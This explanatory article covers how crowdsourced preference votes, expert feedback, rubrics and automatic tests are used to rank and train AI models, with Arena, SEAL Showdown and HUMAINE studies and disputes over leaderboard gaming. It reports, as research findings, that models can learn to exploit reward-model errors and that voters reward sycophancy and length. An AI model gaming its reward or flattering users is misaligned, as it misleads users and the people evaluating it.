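# Crowdsourced preference votes and expert feedback in training and evaluating frontier AI models

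## What kinds of human feedback do AI models learn from?

In AI development, human feedback means any judgment a person makes about a model's output that developers then use to measure or change the model. Large language models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. This makes them fluent but doesn't make them useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. No formula defines a helpful answer, so developers ask people to judge. Some of these people are casual voters, members of the public who click on the answer they prefer. Nobody has selected, checked or paid them for knowledge of the subject. Others are domain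 experts, such as physicians, lawyers, programmers or scientists, whom a company pays to check work in their own field. When software can check the outcome of a task, developers can run a test instead of asking for an opinion.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user writes: "I want to borrow $200,000 for a house at a fixed 6 percent over 30 years. What will I pay each month, and can I afford it on $4,000 of take-home pay?" Model A gives a warm, page-long answer with headings and a sample budget, puts the payment at $1,000 a month and calls the loan comfortably affordable. Model B replies in two plain sentences, saying that the payment is $1,199, about 30 percent of take-home pay, and that the loan is probably affordable. B's figure is correct, while A's covers only the first month's interest (6 percent of $200,000, divided by 12) and not repayment of the loan itself.

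A preference vote is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, usually made without knowing which model wrote which. Suppose answer A proposes an appealing budget with an arithmetic error, and answer B gets the arithmetic right. A voter who checks the arithmetic picks B, but one who likes A's budget and doesn't check may well pick A. Either way, the developer learns only which answer won.

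A mortgage adviser who writes a correction gives the developer much more information. The adviser might note that A's figure covers only interest, and that B got the payment right but left out property tax and insurance, which could push the monthly cost well past 30 percent. The adviser could instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. It might assign five points for a payment within a few dollars of $1,199, three for mentioning tax and insurance, and two for asking about other debts. A scores 0 out of 10 and B scores 5. The developer now knows that B is better and what it lacks, and can apply the rubric to other answers without consulting the adviser again.

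An automatic test would compare each figure with $1,199.10, fail A and pass B. It costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't check whether this borrower can afford the house, which may be the half of the question the user cares about more.

### Measuring a model and changing it

Developers use these judgments to evaluate and train models. Evaluation means scoring or ranking existing models so that a developer can decide which version to release or a customer can decide which to buy. Training means changing a model so that it produces more of what the judges approved. Much of that training uses a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to measure how good an attempt was.

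| Kind of feedback | Use in evaluation | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vote | Win rates and leaderboard scores | Examples for a reward model, which then scores new answers |
| Written correction | Diagnosis of particular failures; hard to add up into a score | Improved answers for the model to imitate |
| Rubric | A score for each answer | A reward for each attempt |
| Automatic test | Share of tasks passed | A verifiable reward, computed from the outcome |

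Flawed judgments do different damage in evaluation and in training. If voters favor warm answers with bad arithmetic, a leaderboard built on their votes misleads its readers. A model trained on the same votes drifts toward such answers, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. In *Lecture 8* (2026) of a course on these methods, Nathan Lambert describes developers as compressing many human concerns into one number and then optimizing hard for it.

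The same vote can be used for both training and evaluation. LMArena (2025), the company behind the best-known public voting site, wrote that it shares a percentage of its data with the companies whose models it ranks, to help them improve those models.

Written corrections need an extra step before a model can train on them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an early paper on the problem, describes one method. Researchers give a model its own first answer and a person's comment on it, ask for several revisions, and train the model on the revision that best incorporates the comment. The paper also showed that success depends heavily on the model. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time and the smallest about 1 percent. Models have improved a great deal since, but Lambert still describes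 written critiques as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers do not use extensively.

### From votes to a ranking

The voting site now called Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration among five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models to answer side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting until ready to decide, then votes for A or B, calls it a tie, or marks both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so a visitor cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes.

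The site's founders asked people to compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena*, a large crowd of strangers will not share a consistent grading scale, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. To keep the votes blind, they filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. Visitors can also choose which models to chat with, but those votes do not count toward the leaderboard.

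No voter sees more than a few of the possible pairings, so the site needs a way to combine millions of separate contests into one list. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Every competitor gets a single strength score, R, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If one model leads another by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. Adding 1 gives 1.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64 percent of their comparisons. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a 400-point lead gives about 91 percent.

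To calculate the scores, software searches for the set that would make the votes people cast most probable. Two models that were never compared directly can still be placed on the same scale through opponents they have in common. The numbers 400 and 10 have no special significance. Arena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the range of Elo ratings, which are used in chess, and calls this step purely cosmetic. The site once used Elo itself, but Chiang and colleagues replaced it with Bradley–Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation. Another reason, according to Arena's help page, is that the Bradley–Terry formula can easily include extra factors, such as style control, which corrects for the effect of length and formatting on votes.

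On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon ranked first and second, with 1,527 and 1,520 points. Under the rating formula, that 7-point gap means the leader should win 51 percent of comparisons between the two. It should win 55 percent against the model in fifteenth place, which is 34 points behind. Granite 4.1 8B, a far smaller and cheaper model, is 222 points behind the leader but should still beat it in more than one comparison in five. Models near the top of the list therefore differ little in how often voters prefer their answers.

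Chiang and colleagues calculated a margin of uncertainty around each model's score. When they ranked the models, they counted one as beaten by another only if the other's whole margin lay above its own, so several models could share a rank.

However, a single score per model cannot represent circular preferences, in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert warns that human preferences on complicated questions can be circular in this way. The score also averages over whatever visitors ask. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described, 77 percent of conversations were in English and the average length was 1.3 exchanges, so a 64 percent win rate there mostly reflects first replies in short English conversations. The models may rank differently for a lawyer working on a forty-page contract.

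### From comparisons to a reward

Training on preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarizing text. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 in 2022, set the pattern for chatbots. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, but did not select for profession.

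The contractors first wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, giving the answer they thought a good model should give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors made up some of the prompts themselves, and others came from people trying out earlier versions of the model.

Next came comparisons. On a set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so this yields comparisons much faster than showing two answers at a time. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

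loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, the sigmoid gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the reward model scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss rises to 2.13, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce it.

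A reward model is based on the same Bradley–Terry model as a leaderboard, but it scores each answer instead of each AI model. It can score answers that no person has read, which makes the final step possible.

In that step, InstructGPT wrote answers to 31,000 other prompts, for which the team had collected no human judgments. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team subtracted a penalty from the score when the model became too different from the version trained on demonstrations. Without a penalty like this, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, producing text that scores well but that people would not like.

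The loss function contains a prompt, a winner and a loser, but not the reason for the choice. If voters picked answer B in the mortgage example, its correct figure, brevity or plain tone could each explain the result, and only the pattern across thousands of other pairs can favor one explanation over another. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors evaluate the finished models and flag invented facts, harmful advice and ignored instructions, but the reward model's loss did not include those flags. The strength of a preference is usually left out too. In Anthropic's early work, people marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert almost everyone now reduces such marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

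Even so, the method worked very well when judged by contractors' preferences. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data showed about the same preference.

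The contractors' judgments were noisier than those results suggest. They agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 72 percent of the choices made by people whose comparisons it had trained on, and 70 percent of those made by other people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model now followed the wishes of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Other people had written most of the prompts used in the comparisons, so the contractors had to guess what the original user wanted.

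### From forty contractors to millions of voters

Chatbot Arena removed that guesswork, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. They are also unpaid. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* (2026), a profile by a private-market research firm, describes the arrangement as free use of the models in exchange for evaluations. Chiang and colleagues began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 from some 90,000 users by January 2024. By April 2025 LMArena counted more than 3 million, and that spring the founders announced that the project would become a company.

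According to Arena's news archive (2026), the company launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025, raised $150 million from investors in early January 2026, and took its present name later that month. The Next Web (2026) describes the service as detailed performance analytics for AI labs and other businesses, drawn from the site's users. In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the platform had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, along with annualized revenue of $100 million. The vote total far exceeds the 9.2 million behind the text leaderboard because it covers the whole platform, which also ranks image, video and coding models. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in a further funding round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200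 Million Series B* (2026).

### Who should judge?

Arena's founders argue that ordinary users are the right judges of AI models because companies build the models for them. In slides for a 2024 conference, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Angelopoulos has compared voting on the site to democracy, and when the company raised money in January 2026, Reuters reported its argument that measuring the real utility of AI requires real users. Arena has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells evaluations based on those users. The argument is still a serious one, because voters know what they wanted when they typed the prompt and aren't paid to hurry through a queue.

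People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, which can make it hard for them to judge the replies. In the founders' slides, the voter in the sample vote picks a correct, well-organized reply over one that misreads the question. The borrower who likes the sample budget and never checks the sum is a harder case for the founders.

This leads to the rival claim that only experts can judge hard work. Firms that recruit professionals and sell their judgments to AI labs have their own obvious interest in that claim. The disagreement is about a premise behind all preference data, which Lambert describes as judging being far easier than writing. On this view, people can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they could not yet produce the better one. That is plausible for a short poem about a goldfish, one of Lambert's examples. But a reader who could not have written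 a diagnosis or a legal brief may not be able to find the mistake in it either. LMArena replies that its voters already include subject experts, "people you can't hire through labeling firms". That may be true, but the ranking method that Chiang and colleagues published gives a cardiologist's vote on a question about heart drugs no more weight than anyone else's.

Some developers prefer to check outcomes, where they can, rather than ask for opinions. Lambert describes preferences as what the field uses when there is no right answer, and notes that where there is one, software can make the judgment. In mathematics, a correct solution beats an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase", a few lines of code can check that every letter is lowercase, though a reader still has to judge whether the description is good. Lambert reports that in narrow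 domains like these, automatically built comparisons can train a model better than human judgments of quality.

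## What do casual voters reward?

Surge AI believes the typical Arena voter behaves like the borrower who likes the sample budget and never checks the payment. Surge sells AI labs feedback from experts and other skilled workers, so it gains if those labs lose faith in free public votes. In a blog post attacking the site, the company claimed that "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite". It argued that developers could climb the leaderboard by making answers longer and adding bold headers, bullet points and emojis, whether or not the content was true.

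Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one vote, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area (117 square inches versus about 64). The losing answer had pointed out the difference. In another, the winning answer put one of Dorothy's lines from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

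The 52 percent figure is harder to use than the examples because Surge did not say who rechecked the votes, how it picked them or how it treated ties. If all 500 votes were straight choices between two answers, the voters agreed with Surge 48 percent of the time, slightly less than the 50 percent expected by chance. Some disagreement is normal even among trained people. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT disagreed with one another about 27 percent of the time. Surge also attributed the cake-pan vote to the winning answer's confident look, but this is a guess because votes don't include reasons.

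Researchers with no commercial stake had raised similar worries. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive answers sounded and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and AI judges, who rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Search Arena*, found that voters on Arena's board for models that search the web favored answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

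### Long answers on SEAL Showdown

The starkest figures on length come from Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the technical report on a leaderboard the company launched that September. Scale also sells human feedback. The votes come from users of its own chat application, which sometimes offers them a comparison mid-conversation. If a user accepts, the next reply appears in two versions side by side, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival, with both models' names hidden. The user chooses left, right, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner.

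An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The two figures do not add up to 100 because some comparisons end in a tie.) But 2,000 tokens is a very large gap, since *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economic study of Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, found that the average answer was 785 tokens long. An answer that much shorter than its rival may have left out much of what the user wanted.

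Scale's users were better educated than Surge's phrase suggests. Scale placed 56.6 percent of them in its "graduate" and "professional" groups and only 5.1 percent in the group with a high school education or less. A bachelor's degree and a job in a professional field were enough to qualify for the professional group. Still, most of the users had been to college, and as a whole they strongly favored long answers, so general education does not remove the effect. The effect could be weaker in some groups, because Scale did not break the figures down by education. A degree in one subject also does not make a user an expert on prompts about other subjects.

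Formatting also affected votes. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text without headings or bold type, and it rose from ninth place to fifth once Scale corrected for formatting. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

### Correcting for style

Arena's own team had reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), after people asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. They kept the Bradley–Terry model and added a term for style:

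P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. For length, z starts from this ratio:

(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Dividing the difference in length by the answers' combined length makes it proportional. A 20-token gap measures 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

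Suppose two models are equally strong, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200. The ratio is 400/800, or 0.5. If γ were 0.8 (an invented value), the sum inside the sigmoid would be 0.4 and A would win 60 percent of the time. To fit those wins, the plain Bradley–Terry model would have to rate A about 70 points above B, which is twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on the leaderboard of November 2026. With the style term, A and B keep equal strengths and γ accounts for A's extra wins.

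The software estimates every β and γ together. It can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when they write more than usual, γ goes up. If a model wins just as often with its shorter answers, those wins raise its β instead. Li and colleagues also gave separate weights to the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and found that length mattered far more than the rest. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

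A regression like this can correct only for what someone has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the team added emojis and tone in 2025, using a Google model to sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five levels from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. They lost to very negative replies 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and enjoy the result. Adding tone and emojis to the regression lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7, which has a drier tone.

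Style control can also give a model too little credit for good answers. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression cannot separate the effect of the extra words from that of the better reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials. Style control also doesn't correct for mistakes. The vote for the wrong cake pan still counts as a win, though a slightly smaller one if the answer was also longer.

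### A study in which length did not win

Prolific, which recruits people online for research, describes casual voters more favorably in *The State of HUMAINE*. The report covers a study in which each participant talks to two anonymous models about a subject they choose, compares them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and then picks an overall winner. The run that continued through June 2026 included 51 models, 50,769 votes with a clear winner, and 23,707 people from the general population of the United Kingdom and the United States.

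To find out what those votes rewarded, Prolific had language models score the conversations on other features, such as how well a model achieved the user's goal, how much it flattered and how wordy it was. For every win by a less effective model that was wordier or more flattering, there were 2.49 wins by a more effective model that was neither. Prolific also reported that surface appeal decided 6.6 to 9 percent of contests and that substance decided 6 to 10 percentage points more, which suggests that roughly three votes in four belonged to neither group.

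Prolific gives a fuller account using odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.28 means a typical advantage in a feature (one standard deviation) multiplies a model's odds of winning by 1.28.

| Advantage over the rival | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effective at the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| More sycophantic | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
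| Wordier | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The last column is calculated from the within-model ratio, which accounts for each model's overall strength. Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Voters gave it a small but clear reward, which was about the same whether or not the answer was good. The pooled ratio is much larger, at 1.33 compared with 1.12 within models. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this explanation is hard to follow. Weak models lose more often, so their flattery should lower the pooled ratio. One would expect a higher pooled ratio if the models that won more also flattered more.

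When Prolific removed the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence, the ranking of models barely changed, and the new order correlated with the old one at 0.99. Flattery that helps nearly every model doesn't change which ones rank highest, but it can still make all of them more sycophantic if developers train on the votes.

HUMAINE provides some support for Surge's claim about confidence. Answers that expressed an appropriate amount of doubt did slightly worse than competing answers, with an odds ratio of 0.91. Caoui found that Arena voters disliked tentative answers but also liked assertive answers slightly less than neutral ones.

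Prolific's findings on length may differ from Showdown's partly because the two companies measured different things. Scale counted tokens, while Prolific says AI judges produced its surface scores. Prolific calls the feature both "verbosity" and "length", so it is unclear whether a long answer counts as verbose when it needs the space. Prolific says that long answers win when they are complete and lose when they are padded. If its judges counted only padding as verbosity, both results could be true.

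The voters also had different tasks. A Showdown user sees two versions of one reply, and the longer one may look more thorough at a glance. A HUMAINE participant has whole conversations with both models before choosing, which leaves more time to tire of long replies, and some complained of "walls of text" and "a thesis every time". Scale's 20 and 67 percent are also raw win rates, so they may partly reflect the strength of the wordier models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was among the wordiest and best-liked models in 2025. Model strength cannot be the whole explanation, since Scale's regression still found a preference for length after accounting for it.

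Caoui's estimates from Arena votes agree with Scale's. Longer answers did better, on average, for every kind of task, but people's preferences varied widely. Taken at face value, his figures imply that about one user in four prefers the shorter answer. He warns that his measure of length also picks up completeness, the same problem Li and colleagues had. An experiment that padded the same answer to different lengths and showed the versions to random groups of voters would do much to settle whether voters reward length itself.

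Prolific has as much commercial interest in its conclusion as Surge has in the opposite one. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* describes Prolific as selling access to verified participants and specialized evaluation work, and puts its annualized revenue at about $350 million in April 2026. Outsiders cannot rescore the HUMAINE conversations because Prolific does not release them, fearing that developers would train on them.

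### How much does intelligence count?

Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, treated each Arena vote as a consumer's choice between two products. His data held 241,768 votes from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025, and he used only those on English conversations. He estimated how much voters valued the visible features of an answer, such as length, tables, tone and reading difficulty, and how much they valued the model's abilities, which he measured mainly by its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Models with higher test scores won more votes, which suggests that voters don't respond only to presentation.

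He then asked why the models available in July 2025 were worth more to users than those of July 2024. To separate intelligence from style, he recalculated the value of the 2025 models as if they still wrote in the average style of 2024. For people who choose the best model for each question, greater intelligence accounted for 61 percent of the gain and changes in style for the rest. Intelligence accounted for 71 percent of the gain in coding and 56 percent in practical advice.

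This calculation counts length as style, so the 61 percent is too low if some of the extra length in longer answers was useful content. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Caoui notes that Arena attracts researchers, engineers and enthusiasts, who may notice differences in quality that other people would miss. Even so, a split of about three to two means that style has a substantial influence on votes but doesn't explain most of what voters like.

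Casual voters gave models surprisingly little credit for reasoning, or working through a problem before replying. On Arena, reasoning models were less popular than other models with the same test scores. On Showdown, the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on hard prompts but had no consistent advantage overall, because most prompts were easy. In HUMAINE, reasoning models got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half on preference. Caoui attributes this to slow replies, but his data contained no response times, and Scale's users tended to prefer slower answers. Prolific's explanation is that these models come across as careful and clinical when people want something livelier.

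### One ranking for many users

A leaderboard score averages over people as well as prompts. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) examined how well that average represents individual voters. From a public set of 2023 Arena votes, they selected the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times and calculated a separate ranking of up to 20 models for each. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that equals 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after every vote.

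The data are too thin to support Gârbacea and colleagues' conclusion that a single leaderboard misleads most users. The users they studied submitted 59 different prompts on average, and each prompt involves two models, so a typical user saw each of the 20 models about six times. With so few comparisons, personal rankings would differ considerably even if everyone had identical tastes. The researchers calculated the uncertainty in the average across users, but this does not show how much of each personal ranking was due to chance. The same votes from the same people produced both 0.04 and 0.43, which suggests that the method of calculation matters a great deal with so little data.

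Better evidence that users differ comes from Caoui, who pooled everyone's votes and estimated how much tastes varied around the average. People largely agreed about the value of knowledge and reasoning, and their preferences there varied more by task than by person. They disagreed much more about formatting and tone. Someone who hates bullet points and emojis therefore has reason to distrust the order of closely ranked models, but less reason to doubt that a model near the top is more capable than one near the bottom.

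In HUMAINE, age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1 percent of the differences in how people judged, so sorting users by age or nationality would not help much. In about 42 percent of votes, ratings on nearly all qualities favored the same model. In 41 percent, the choice rested on some qualities while the others were tied, and in 17 percent the voter picked a model despite rating it worse on at least one quality. Personal habits were more informative than demographics. People who had judged in a particular way were 2.7 times as likely as chance to do so again, even with other models and topics.

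### Checking the facts behind a vote

Neither HUMAINE nor Caoui's study shows whether voters choose answers that are true. Prolific measured substance by asking an AI judge whether the user's goal was met. Caoui measured the model's intelligence, but a model that scores well on tests can still give a wrong answer. Arena addressed the question directly in July 2026 with a factuality ranking. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if credible sources on the internet support it.

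Arena starts with a random sample of contests on which people have already voted. Software breaks each answer into individual claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check online. It would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job." AI agents then search the web and give each claim a probability of being true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims verified as true or false. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual contest. A wider margin counts as a stronger win.

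Every contest in the sample can now have two results, one from the voter and one from the fact-check. Arena looks for the single set of model scores that best fits both, by making this quantity as small as possible:

loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on facts

Both losses are ordinary Bradley–Terry losses, and Arena adds a small penalty on extreme scores. The weight w ranges from zero, where the ranking depends only on votes, to 100 percent, where it depends only on facts. The default is 25 percent.

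Arena needs both the factual contest and the votes because a model could do well on facts by saying almost nothing. Suppose someone asks about a drug interaction, and one model declines to answer while the other gives a correct explanation. The refusal contains no false claims, so Arena scores the factual contest as a tie. If the explanation had been false, the refusal would have won that contest. But people rarely vote for an answer that does not help them, and votes carry three-quarters of the weight.

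Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 contests on its text board and 40,000 on its search board. On the text board, 87 percent of claims were true. Answers averaged five claims each, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. Answers on legal and government topics were the least accurate.

Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models held steady or rose, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Long answers may be part of the reason, because adding facts can make an answer look comprehensive and win the vote but also creates more chances for error.

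This supports part of Surge's case, and it comes from Arena, the company with the most to lose from it. Arena now argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, and that it makes more sense to look for errors than to treat an attractive style as a sign of them. But a weak correlation between the scores of whole models does not mean that voters usually pick the false answer. Arena could test that more directly by counting how often voters chose the less accurate answer in the contests it has already checked.

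The fact-check also has limitations. It averages over claims, so a wrong date counts as much as a wrong dose, and an answer with one true statement scores higher than an answer with twenty true statements and one false one. It also skips anything that can't be verified on the web, including much of the judgment people pay professionals for. Visitors see the fact-check ranking only if they turn it on in the leaderboard's filters.

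## How easily can a public ranking be steered?

A model's place on a public leaderboard can mislead even if every voter judges carefully, because its developer may have tested many private versions and published only the best score, or trained the model to suit the site's voters. Dishonest or random votes may also have moved the model up or down. Critics of Arena often treat these as one problem, but they differ in size, and a rule that stops one may have no effect on another.

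### Picking the best of many private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by a team from the AI company Cohere and several universities and research institutes, made private testing a public controversy. Cohere's models compete on Arena, and the study began after the company noticed that the site seemed to show one of them to voters too rarely.

The team combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In a sample from January to March 2025, it found 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4. It found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had 43 counting those on Arena's board for models that read images. Developers saw these models' scores privately and did not have to publish the ones they disliked.

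Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,400. Different voters compare each copy with different opponents, so its measured score differs from the true one by a random amount. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, most copies score between 1,390 and 1,410, but the highest of the ten scores averages about 1,415. A developer who publishes only that score gains about 15 points by luck. Each extra copy adds less to the expected gain, which is about 6 points with two copies, 20 with 27 and 22 with 50.

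The gain shrinks as new votes come in after the release. If the winning copy earned its 1,415 from 3,000 votes and then receives another 3,000, the new votes are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. On average they would give a score of 1,400, which lowers the combined score to about 1,407. After 27,000 new votes, the combined score would be about 1,401.

The team tried this on Arena itself in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. If those are 95 percent margins, identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with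 nine models between them. Some of that gap may be luck and some may be a real preference among voters, but one pair of scores isn't enough to tell how much of each.

### Arena's reply

Arena replied that the gain from luck is real but small. In its simulation, choosing the best of 50 identical copies after 3,000 votes added about 11 points, and the gain shrank toward zero as voting continued. By the arithmetic above, a gain of that size implies errors with a standard deviation of about 5 points. An 11-point lead raises a model's chance of winning a contest from 50 to less than 52 percent, which few users would notice. But it is larger than the 7 points that separated first and second place in November 2026, so it could decide which company tops the list until more votes arrive.

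Arena objected most strongly to a simulation in the paper that suggested a gain of 100 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the result depended on how widely the researchers chose to spread the versions' scores. It also argues that they mistook the benefit of choosing a better version for luck. Differently trained versions of a model do differ in how much voters like them, and Arena considers helping developers find the best one part of a benchmark's purpose. This objection is sound. The revised paper also leaves the size of the effect unclear, reporting about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Still, a developer with 27 attempts learns much more about what voters like than a developer with one.

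Arena also denied favoring any developer. It said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. This suggests that the earlier policy had not made the option clear, and a small lab that did not know about it could not have used it.

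The dispute over access to data was partly about definitions. Arena said the paper claimed that open-source models made up 8.8 percent of the leaderboard, and put the true figure for open models at 40.9 percent. Arena's figure includes models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose makers do not publish everything needed to rebuild them. The revised paper reports that fully open models received 8.9 percent of the data and models that are only downloadable received 29.7 percent, which together come close to Arena's total. OpenAI and Google each received about 20 percent. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that the biggest labs make many of them.

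The team had counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing to voters, though only 47 were on the official list of retired models. Arena now keeps a public list of all models it has retired from these contests. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the label it introduced in September 2025 covers more models, because it applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release.

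The team had also asked Arena to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena has done neither. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena allows multiple private versions "subject to our system's constraints" and shares the results only with the developer. Private testing is common. In 2025, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside about 400 public ones.

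In slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated their paper's findings on private testing and unequal access to data. The two sides, which both have a commercial stake in the answer, still disagree about whether developers had equal access in practice and whether the scores of unreleased models should stay private.

Leaderboards that do not use votes have the same problem with lucky winners. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2 percent was 0.9 points too high. In 2025, the typical new record on that benchmark beat the old one by only 0.8 points.

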